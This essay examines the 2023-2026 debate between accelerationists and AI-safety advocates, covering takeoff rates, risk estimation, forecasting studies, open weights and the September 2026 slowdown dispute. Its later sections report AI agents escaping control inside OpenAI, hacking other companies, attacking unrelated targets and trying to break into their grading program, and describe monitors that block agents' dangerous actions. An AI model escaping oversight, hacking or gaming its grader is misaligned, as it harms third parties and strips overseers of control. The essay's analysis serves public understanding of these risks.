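In July 2026 an OpenAI employee who posts as roon asked Verdon on X whether e/acc could lead to anything but a "machine god", and objected that one self-replicating pattern might take nearly everything. Because roon worked for one of the companies building the most advanced AI, Verdon could not easily dismiss this as hostility to technology.

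This is a serious objection to the claim that competition spreads power. Verdon wants many different systems to compete for growth, but such a competition can have a single winner. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Buterin had explained how this might happen. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, the leader pulls further ahead.

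Suppose one AI starts 10% ahead of another. If both double in ability every year, the first is still 10% ahead after nine years. Now suppose that each AI's growth rate rises in proportion to its ability, starting at 10% a year for the weaker and 11% for the stronger. An AI with starting ability *a* then has, after *t* years, an ability of

*a* / (1 − 0.1*at*).

If two AIs start with abilities of 1 and 1.1, the stronger one is 22% ahead after five years and eleven times as capable after nine. Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by a hundred. Whoever made that discovery could find all the other improvements before anyone else. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, he returned to the subject in late 2026 and argued that safety should not depend on one laboratory's decisive lead.

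The arithmetic doesn't account for imitation. Rivals who can copy the leader's discoveries may catch up, which is one of the better arguments for open source. Verdon could also reply to roon with an example from biology. All known life descends from a common ancestor, so one self-replicating pattern did once take over, and its descendants include bacteria, oak trees and people. An AI that took over might diversify in the same way, but people would not necessarily survive alongside its descendants.

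## Can the risk be estimated, and who has to prove it?

Buterin's arithmetic shows how one AI could get far ahead of all the others, but not how likely that is. Verdon doubts that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. He expects people who fear one to explain how it would happen, while Leahy expects people who want to build the technology to say how they would know when to stop.

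### One chain of events or many

Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he asks "AI doomers" to trace the events that would lead to doom and give "a good probability for each transition". He said that very often one of the steps is physically impossible or highly unlikely.

This is a strong challenge because probabilities shrink quickly when they are multiplied. Suppose everyone dies only if six things happen in turn: a company builds an AI far more capable than people, the AI has goals its makers did not intend, nobody notices in time, it acquires the means to do great harm, attempts to stop it fail, and its plans leave no human survivors. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability that everyone dies is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%.

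Safety advocates reply that many different chains of events lead to disaster, so refuting one proves little. If there are twenty independent chains, each with six steps that have a 50% chance of following from the last, the probability that all six steps of at least one chain occur is 1 − (1 − 0.5⁶)²⁰, or about 27%.

However, chains that all involve AI are unlikely to be independent. If the twenty share their first three steps, which together have a probability of 12.5%, the total falls to about 12%. Adding more chains that depend on those steps cannot raise it above 12.5%. A sceptic should therefore question the steps that most chains share. Verdon's doubt about tiny robots applies only to the chains that contain them. Good evidence that capable AIs rarely develop harmful goals would remove most of the others, leaving mainly those in which people misuse AI.

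The calculation for a single chain has faults too. Nobody measured the 50%, and the answer would be 26% at 80% a step or 0.006% at 20%. The number of steps is also arbitrary, since splitting one step into two and giving each 50% halves the result without any new evidence. People also easily forget that each step assumes the earlier ones have happened. An AI that has already deceived its makers is probably good at resisting shutdown as well, so judging the steps separately gives too low a figure.

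The same method can produce the opposite conclusion. If survival requires six things to go right, each with a 50% chance, people have a 1.6% chance of surviving. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes a worried participant in their study who recognised both versions. The participant gave "Extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that it needs several things to happen together, as one of the sceptics' best arguments, and "Non-extinction looks conjunctive" as one of the best on the other side. Which calculation is right depends on whether a very capable AI, if nobody took special care, would be harmless until several things went wrong, as Verdon's assumes, or dangerous until several things went right, as his opponents' assumes.

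Five minutes before he described his challenge, Verdon told Fridman that a proper estimate would have to add up all possible futures, including those that do not readily come to mind. He was criticizing people who imagine only disasters, but his point also explains why a single chain is not enough, because finding an implausible step in one chain leaves the rest of the sum unchanged.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the same study, debated who bears the burden of proof. One thought it naturally falls on people who expect a break with the past. Nothing has ever wiped out humanity, so sceptics can point to the record, while worried people need theory to explain why the future will be different. Another reader accepted this but did not think it helped the worried side. This reader wrote that long, complicated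 arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that it is a bad sign when one fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records.

The burden of proof also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Governments make drug companies show that a new medicine is safe, but they don't ask restaurants to test new recipes on volunteers. Buterin's four-year delay would be worthwhile, on rough figures, if it reduced the chance of extinction by between one and three percentage points. Its supporters would have to show that the risk was at least that large and that waiting would reduce it, but not that extinction was likely.

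### Leahy's dice

Leahy's comparison with dice does not depend on any particular chain of events. Suppose each dangerous new technology has a 1% chance of destroying humanity. The chance of surviving a hundred of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that one of them destroys humanity is about 63%.

The calculation assumes that people never get better at handling such technologies. If they learned enough from each one to make the next one 5% less risky, the total risk of disaster would never exceed about 18%. People have some chance of surviving forever only if the sum of all the future risks is finite. Even if disaster is certain sooner or later, it may take a very long time. If the second technology is half as risky as the first, the third is a third as risky as the first, and so on, the sum is infinite and disaster is certain, but people would get through nearly 10³⁰ technologies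 before the chance of disaster reached one half.

Accelerationists can point out that since the industrial revolution, technology has made life much better and no invention has killed everyone. If a hundred of those inventions had each carried a 5% risk of doing so, people would have had only a 0.6% chance of surviving them all, so the record is strong evidence against a risk that high. It is weak evidence against a 1% risk, which would have left people a 37% chance of surviving. The evidence is weaker still because only survivors can examine it. A viewer of the Leahy debate who thought this was the best argument for e/acc also cautioned that technology has a good record partly because governments stopped its worst abuses.

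The dice analogy also doesn't show that going slowly is safer. If each invention carries a risk, halving the pace spreads the same hundred rolls over twice as many years. The extra time helps only if people use it to make the inventions safer, which is why Leahy's case depends so much on the institutions he wants to build. Other dangers, such as asteroids and natural epidemics, come with each year, and faster progress would shorten the time people are exposed to them.

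### Does chaos make p(doom) meaningless?

Verdon also refuses to give a p(doom) because he thinks the world is chaotic. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the present state grows exponentially, at a rate called the Lyapunov exponent. If the error doubles every day, it is about a thousand times larger after ten days, and measuring the present ten times more accurately extends a useful forecast by only about three days. This is why nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next month.

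Chaos interferes much less with forecasts of broad outcomes. The atmosphere is chaotic, but Montreal will still be warmer in July than in January. The result of a die roll is also highly sensitive to the throw, which is why people use probabilities for dice. The question for p(doom) is whether extinction is as hard to predict as a shower or as easy to predict as the seasons. Yudkowsky thinks it is closer to the seasons, since he told Hotz that the outcome was much easier to predict than the date. Leahy's two near-misses from the Cold War suggest that survival can depend on small accidents, which supports Verdon's view of the world but is not reassuring.

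Verdon's own example was a quantum computing experiment at Google, where even the largest supercomputer could not calculate the probabilities of certain individual results. But physicists knew how the probabilities should be distributed over all the results together, and they used this to check that the machine worked.

He also made a long-range forecast in the same answer. He said the laws of physics make systems that grow and copy themselves more likely in the future, so people should accelerate. If such a broad prediction is possible in a chaotic world, he can't object to his opponents' predictions merely because they are long-range.

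Verdon added that anyone who could estimate such things accurately would be rich from trading shares. But a bet on human extinction never pays, so traders have no financial reason to get that estimate right. An insurer can also set a sensible price for flood cover without knowing which houses will flood.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, makes a better version of Verdon's complaint. It argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, whereas uncertainty about a fair die comes from randomness, and that a single probability hides the difference. If a die has a star on one side and might have stars on three others, the probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. CSET calls the lower figure Belief and the upper one Plausibility. Someone could likewise say that the evidence firmly supports a 1% chance of catastrophe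 and does not rule out 40%. Such a range avoids false precision but still gives a government something to act on.

If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say that it is small, so the argument from chaos undermines confidence on both sides. Someone who thinks estimates of 0.1% and 20% are equally likely to be right should act as if the risk were about 10%. Someone certain of doom should lower their estimate because of the same uncertainty.

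It is less clear whether such a person should go ahead or wait. One reason to wait is that people can build later what they decline to build today, but they cannot reverse an extinction. Yet the effects of waiting are also hard to foresee. A pause might let a careless developer take the lead, or delay a medicine that would have stopped an epidemic. Chaos gives no reason to accelerate, and the case for caution comes from the permanence of extinction.

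### Is a fast takeoff under way?

In 2023, Verdon told Fridman that he doubted there would be a fast takeoff and expected "one big exponential". He rejected the idea that growth could become infinite on a definite date, and he was right that physical limits prevent this. But an exponential takeoff can still be fast. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three years.

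AI has recently improved at about that rate on one measure. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks how long a person would need to do the tasks that AI can reliably complete on its own. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, that length used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes. Going from four-minute tasks to eight-hour tasks takes four years at the old rate and 28 months at the new one. A single exponential has a constant doubling time, so the change counts against Verdon's description, although progress may have moved from one steady rate to a faster one.

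AI could also speed up its own development by taking over AI research, one of the subjects of Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. Leading means that the AI does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the share Claude led was under 1% in February, and that Claude worked at least as a collaborator on more than 90% of the work.

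Claude has also improved at judging research. The Next Web describes a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its score against the human researchers' choices rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes where this could lead. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and is far more capable than people by the end of that year, which would be a fast takeoff by any ordinary definition.

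Anthropic's figures also give Verdon some support. Claude did none of the measured work entirely by itself. Claude also investigated how Anthropic's staff did each task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much the AI contributed, so the 26% depends partly on the model's judgement of its own role. The 26% also measures a share of the work, not a gain in speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 35% faster. Even at 90%, the gain could not exceed tenfold, because the remaining tenth would still take as long as before. The true gains could be higher, since Claude helps with most of the rest, but experiments still take time and computing power, so Verdon's argument that a clever system must wait for information from the world applies here.

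*AI 2027* is a story about one possible future, and someone who shares Verdon's distrust of prediction could disregard it. But evidence from 2026 makes a fast takeoff more likely than it seemed when he dismissed the idea, and it should be much clearer by the end of 2027 who was right.

### Would people stop once AI misbehaved?

Some argue that it is too early to act on AI risk, while others ask how anyone would know when the time had come. The answer depends partly on how fast AI progresses. Waiting for a warning is sensible if people can respond before the danger arrives. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, a law that takes two years to pass will apply to systems that can do tasks 64 times as long as was possible when the law was proposed.

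One of Leahy's defenders compared AI with a comet that has a 10% chance of hitting the Earth in a hundred years, a problem nobody would put off until the comet was close. The comparison is a fair argument against delay, but astronomers can calculate a comet's path and know what they need to deflect. Anyone regulating AI ten years ago would have written rules for very different programs.

Accelerationists often say that people would stop if AI began to misbehave. One of Leahy's critics said that slowing down would be justified if an AI hacked its computer when it was supposed to be playing *Minecraft*. Anthropic's figures on its own AI agents show how hard it is to apply such a test.

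IT之家 reports that the company analysed more than a billion decisions by these agents in August 2026. One system checks actions before they happen and blocks those it finds dangerous. It blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 conversations a week, of which around 50 reach a human reviewer.

Nobody can tell from these numbers alone whether it is time to slow down. An accelerationist could argue that the warning sign has not appeared, because a blocked action is much less serious than a successful attack on a computer. That may be right, but it shows why the sign has to be specific. If nobody says in advance how many dangerous actions are too many, each new total can look only slightly worse than the last.

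The figures also give some support to Verdon's view that companies will pay for reliability for their own reasons. The safeguard blocked a very small share of actions. But the company relies on software for almost all of this supervision, and the figures cannot include anything both systems missed.

Anthropic itself is unsure the rate will stay low. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes the company's scenario in which AI develops its successors without human help. Rare faults could then build on each other, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". The company wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development, but it did not wait for that option before giving Claude so much of its research.

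The accelerationists' best evidence is that the catastrophe has not happened. Laboratories did not pause when the Future of Life Institute asked them to in 2023, and they have since released many far more capable systems to the public.

How reassuring the safe years so far are depends on what a person had predicted. A 20% risk by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is about 0.3% a year, which implies a 99% chance of reaching December 2026 safely. Someone who in 2023 thought that prediction and no risk at all were equally likely should now give the prediction a 49.7% chance, almost unchanged. If the prediction had been a 20% risk by the end of 2026, their confidence in it should fall from 50% to 44%. Most safety advocates expect the danger to come from systems more capable than today's, so these safe years are even weaker evidence against their view. The record is the strongest evidence against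 fears about particular models, such as those that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-2.

### An experiment with 22 forecasters

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute studied why informed people disagree so much about AI risk. It recruited eleven sceptics and eleven people who were concerned about the risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them.

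The participants worked for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31, far longer than any public debate. They read background material and argued in an online forum. Every two weeks, they also met a member of the other group on a video call, where each had to summarise the other's views. At the end, both groups could state the other side's arguments well.

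| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses people's thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
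| AI causes extinction or another very bad outcome within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI becomes the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups barely moved towards each other. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, not because of anything the sceptics said. The groups agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century and could well do great harm eventually. They disagreed about how soon it would become dangerous and whether it would kill everyone.

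These differences are large enough to change what people should do. On the figures for Buterin's delay, which count only people alive today, someone who accepts the concerned group's 20% should wait four years if that would remove between 5% and 15% of the risk. For someone who accepts 0.12%, no delay is worthwhile, because the whole risk is smaller than the reduction needed to justify one. Yet the sceptics were not accelerationists. Several considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity just as they would to a 25% chance.

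The participants and organisers looked for cruxes, meaning events before 2030 that would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. They proposed about 250, and the participants made forecasts on 33 of them. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off without human help. Rosenberg and colleagues use the forecasts of two participants, given the aliases Blake and Yael, to show how little the answer would settle.

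Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.20% and gave METR's finding a 15% chance. Blake's risk estimate would rise to 0.22% if METR made the finding and fall to 0.196% if it did not. Yael, who was concerned about the risk, put it at 22.9% and gave the finding a 31.5% chance. Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% or fall to 19.4%. The gap between them, now 22.7 percentage points, would therefore widen to 30.3 points with the finding or narrow to 19.2 without it. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two forecasts into a 22% chance of the finding and calculate an expected gap of 21.5 points (the rounded figures here give slightly more). On average, learning the answer would reduce the disagreement by only about 5%.

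Most of that small gain would come from the concerned participants becoming less worried if METR found nothing. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if METR did find these abilities, but thought there was only a 1% chance that it would.

A fast takeoff turned out to be a poor crux too. Ten of the 22 participants said they would raise their estimates of the risk of catastrophe if growth exceeded 15% a year, eight would lower them and four would leave them unchanged. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would bring dangerous AI closer. The debaters have spent a lot of time on the speed of progress, but people who agreed about it could still disagree about the danger.

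Some news would even have driven the groups further apart. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. The concerned participants cared a great deal about this, but most sceptics would have ignored it because they did not trust those researchers' judgement.

The Forecasting Research Institute traces part of the disagreement to the comparisons people start from. The sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of what happened to large mammals when people arrived on their continents. The sceptics also gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about arguments on Fridman's podcast, sorts premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral.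 By that scheme, the forecasters' main dispute was causal, since they agreed that powerful AI was coming but disagreed about what it would do to people.

The study was small, and the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so its medians do not represent experts or the public. It also took place before most of the evidence from 2026. The lack of movement isn't unusual when opponents work together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the researchers who had tried such collaboration reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

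Past accuracy does not yet show which group to trust. *Assessing near-term accuracy* compares 38 forecasts from a 2022 tournament with outcomes known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, and both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.

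## Is the greater danger the AI or the people who control it?

Verdon is less afraid of AI itself than of a government and a few companies controlling it while nobody else has anything comparable. Safety advocates take this danger seriously too, since a permanent dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe. The remedies conflict, though, because spreading AI widely protects people from a monopoly but makes misuse harder to stop, while restricting it does the reverse.

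### The argument that safety rules lead to a cartel

The accelerationist argument begins with the cost of complying with safety rules. A startup with $5 million can't pay for a $10 million audit, but a company that earns billions can easily afford one. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policies the greatest threat to startups.

The argument continues that once the small rivals are gone, the surviving companies and the government have good reason to help each other, because companies want protection from competitors and officials want influence over a powerful technology. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon said such a cartel could have absolute power over the public. He thinks this fear is realistic because people with too much power have repeatedly done horrible things. Even if today's executives are decent, a centre of power attracts people who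 want to take it over. He therefore wants open models to stay close behind the best closed ones, so that no company can dominate.

Verdon would spread control of AI among many people, so that a few corrupt ones could not bring down the whole system. He compares this to the way engineers protect a quantum computer. Single quantum bits are easily disturbed, so engineers spread each piece of information over many of them, and a fault in one place does not destroy it. The comparison works for faults that stay local, but a virus that one person designs with an open model would spread.

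Whether safety rules favour large companies depends on how lawmakers write them. A rule that applies only to companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model costs most startups nothing.

The prediction of a cartel looks stronger than it did in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that leading AI companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. Competition law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to hold back, so an accelerationist has some reason to call this a cartel. But Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with an employee's access, which would make it harder for the companies to abuse their position in secret.

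History supports Verdon's fear of concentrated power, but it doesn't show that dispersing power is always safer, since civil wars have also killed millions. History also offers no precedent for safety advocates' main worry, an AI system that nobody controls. Fridman raised another problem when he told Verdon that slowing AI development could centralise or decentralise power, and so could speeding it up.

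Critics also accuse Andreessen's firm of capturing the government. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, reports that the firm helped launch a $100 million political fund and successfully pushed for an executive order meant to undermine state AI laws, and that its former partners took important government posts. Masnick, of the blog Techdirt, pointed out that Andreessen has long sat on the board of Meta, a large company. Capture can produce too little regulation as well as too much if large investors can persuade a government to drop rules that protect the public.

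### Does defence keep up with attack?

Safety advocates reply that giving everyone a capable AI system also gives it to the worst people. If one person in a million would use AI to kill as many others as possible, that is about 8,000 people worldwide. Most of them lack the skill to do it, but a capable model could supply it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests and cut off suspicious customers. It can do neither once people have the weights, because they can run the model themselves and retrain it to stop refusing.

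Despite this, open weights are tolerable if defenders can keep up with attackers who have the same AI. If they can't, someone has to keep the most dangerous systems away from some people, and whoever does that gains the power Verdon fears. Leahy was trying to raise this problem when he asked about publishing the plans of a fighter jet.

The best evidence so far comes from software. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that by March 2026 Anthropic's model Mythos could hack as well as a national government. In April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing to try to prevent a cybersecurity crisis.

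This may encourage accelerationists, because a repaired flaw is gone for good. But a program's owner has to find the flaw, write the repair and persuade everyone to install it, and an attacker needs only one machine where it hasn't been installed. Glasswing also didn't test what happens when everyone gets a model on the same day, because Anthropic had the model before attackers did.

In early December 2026, American security agencies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid switch to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, saw the news as a reminder that AI will gain abilities nobody anticipated. He wrote that some of these could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. This is a strong argument for letting careful companies stay ahead, since a lead gives them time to warn everyone else.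 But during that time, a few companies could be able to read other people's secrets.

Buterin is more optimistic about defence, even against a superintelligence. In the essay discussed in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, he assumes for the sake of argument that a hostile superintelligent AI exists, but doubts that it could easily kill everyone by biotechnology, hacking or persuasion. One reader objected that such an AI would probably choose a better method than the ones people examine. The objection is reasonable if the AI is far more intelligent than we are, though it is hard to see what evidence could count against it. It is much weaker against Buterin's view of ordinary attackers, whose AI is no better than the defenders'.

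Attackers and defenders with equally capable AI do not act equally fast. An AI might design a virus and a better ventilation system in the same afternoon, but builders would need years to install the ventilation. Current evidence suggests that software defenders can cope if they get a head start. In biology, attackers probably have the advantage. On that evidence, it is defensible to publish most models, but not one that could help a novice make a pandemic virus.

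### Will the market select for safe AI?

Verdon also trusts customers and liability to make AI safe. Amodei, who favours regulation, gives the best example of a market rewarding caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, and he adds that commercial competition also pushes companies away from caution.

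The strongest objection is that a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a month of extra testing would cost a $500 billion company $1 billion in sales and would lower the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The testing is worth $10 billion to the world but at most $0.5 billion to the company, so its shareholders would prefer to skip it.

An AI system can also harm people before it is sold, when customers have had no chance to reject it. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, AI agents began escaping control inside OpenAI in May 2026, and in July they hacked other companies. Amodei describes how a swarm of them attacked targets unrelated to its task, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to break into the program that graded its work. OpenAI disclosed this only at the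 end of July, and outsiders learned in August that it was much worse than the first announcements implied.

Nathan Labenz, who had debated the e/acc founders in 2023, worries about this kind of secrecy. He discussed AI policy with Matt Perault of Andreessen's firm in Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. Labenz was more concerned than Perault that companies would use models internally without the safety standards they apply to public releases. He thought some of the resulting harm might be irreversible, so only prevention would help.

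Verdon could answer that the damage was small and that companies now have a strong reason to avoid repeating it. Industries often become safer by learning from accidents, but this depends on the small accidents coming before the large one. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

### The slowdown dispute of September 2026

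That fear was one of two reasons Amodei gave for slowing down. The other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he published his essay on Saturday 12 September, days after an Anthropic employee had quit over safety concerns. He proposed putting evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among democratic countries, and finally trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm it, but he did not ask anyone to stop training models.

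Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) collects the reactions. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman called the hacking by OpenAI's agents a wake-up call and said the public was right to be afraid of AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the essay pointed towards the right path.

On Monday, President Trump phoned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, while Huang was on stage at a conference, and Huang put him on speakerphone. Trump called the growing concern about AI a "hoax" and said a slowdown would only benefit China. The next day Huang advised companies to "run as fast as you can". He said they needed no new regulations and could hold back products until they knew they were safe.

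In 2023 the e/acc founders had argued mainly with people outside the leading laboratories. Now the heads of several laboratories wanted to go slower, and the most powerful opponents of a slowdown were the president and the dominant maker of AI chips. Andreessen's firm, a16z, still opposed one too. In February 2026, Horowitz, Diamandis and colleagues discussed in *Ben Horowitz* whether AI could or should be paused. Horowitz recalled telling a Biden administration official that regulating AI meant regulating mathematics. This remark proves little, because governments restrict the building of nuclear weapons without regulating physics. The firm also published Lazzarin's podcast episode against a pause.

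Some people who disliked the slowdown were not accelerationists. The investor Michael Burry called the companies self-serving and argued that warning of danger gives them publicity before they sell shares. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, recalled that in 2019 Amodei had thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release. Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, said companies talk about extinction to avoid discussing harms such as autonomous weapons.

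LeCun's example is a fair reason to distrust Amodei's judgement of danger, but an early false alarm is weak evidence about systems that have since broken into other companies. Burry may be right about motives, but Huang had an obvious interest too, since Nvidia sells chips to all the competitors.

The dispute also complicates the prediction of a cartel. The laboratories asked for coordination, as Verdon would have expected, but the president ridiculed their fears. By November, however, Amodei was reporting that a White House accord had advocated evaluators similar to his own. The government had moved towards the companies on that point, but a rule that lets outsiders monitor the companies seems unlikely to protect a cartel.

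### Who would enforce a pause?

Many safety advocates thought Amodei had asked for too little. At a panel in November, Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in training the most advanced models. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state".

Hodak's objection is weak as long as training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, because inspectors could watch chip factories and large data centres and leave private computers alone. The objection becomes stronger as chips and training methods improve, since people can train an equally capable model on fewer machines each year. A two-year pause probably would not need the surveillance Hodak describes, but a pause lasting decades eventually might.

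One company could also pause on its own, without any enforcement. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company stop trying to make its models more capable, move its researchers to safety work and products, and resume if nobody follows, which limits what it stands to lose. Irving doubts that companies would more readily promise to stop if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence. His plan has a milder form of that problem, since the company must still decide when its rivals have failed to follow.

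### What would China do?

Trump's claim that a slowdown helps China depends on China continuing to develop AI. Amodei accepts part of this argument. In his second essay, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants to keep restrictions on chip exports while negotiating with China on safety, and he welcomed a new hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents.

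Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. Writing for the AI Futures Project, he argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He concludes that America needs China's agreement and should pause first to show that it is serious. If China insisted on racing, he says America should resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

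Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so he can rely on America's lead to provide that time. Lifland can't, because he thinks the work will take much longer. The technical question of how much time safety research needs is therefore central to their disagreement about policy towards China.

Scott Alexander, an influential blogger on AI risk, set out one version of an international agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collected criticisms of it, including that America would never do it. That may well be true, but it differs from Trump's objection. If so, the US could prevent an agreement before anyone learned what China would accept.

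### What does a delay cost?

If AI is about to cure diseases, more people would die because of a delay. Amodei makes this point more movingly than most accelerationists. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei still wants to slow AI development because he thinks the extra time would be useful.

Amodei hadn't always thought so. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when studying models for signs of deception was like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn from them. A week earlier, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had responded to Senator Sanders's call for a pause with "Pause to do what?" and argued that stopping could increase the risk of an AI takeover. Studying capable models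 is an answer to Patel's question, so Amodei's argument justifies a delay only if researchers keep working with those models during it.

Existing AI models would continue to bring economic benefits even if developers stopped making models more intelligent. One commenter on *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* expected the economy to grow more than 5% a year if AI stayed at its 2027 level, as people adapted it to robotics and other uses, and more than 10% a year if AI kept improving. On those figures, a five-year halt would leave the economy 28% larger instead of 61% larger. That is a large loss, but the economy would still be growing faster than it usually does today.

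The loss would be far greater if a pause never ended. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on investors' momentum, so a pause would probably bring an AI winter, a long period with little money or interest. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to refusing to let anyone put out the fire on your clothes in case you never get warm again.

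Grace has the better argument about a permanent halt. As wolajacy accepts, computers would keep improving without the investment boom, making it cheaper to start again. But a planned two-year pause could still last ten years if investors left.

Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that even people who care only about safety should oppose a pause, because the versions politicians are most likely to adopt would set safety back. For example, a ban on new American data centres would slow American companies but not foreign ones. This is a good reason to judge a bill by its details, but it isn't an argument against a well-designed agreement.

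### Buterin's case against a safety-minded leader

In late 2026 Buterin used the fear of concentrated power to criticize some safety advocates. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) replies to an essay by Alexander about a strategy called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). Under this strategy, employees who think their company is recklessly building something that could end the world should quit and tell the public why. Alexander opposed it because he wanted to keep open another option, which he called Plan C.

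In Buterin's summary of Plan C, companies that care about safety race to widen their lead over those that don't. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and concentrate on making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up.

Buterin thinks this is much the same as openly nationalist calls for America to win the race, since both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". Alexander himself had distinguished weapons that favour whoever is right, such as logical argument, from those that work equally well for anyone, such as violence, and Buterin counters that racing for a decisive lead is the second kind. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his argument that if several laboratories each believed they were the responsible one, they would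 treat each other's progress as a threat and start an arms race. He also objected that laboratories' plans for sharing the wealth concentrate on their own countries and promise nothing enforceable to anyone else.

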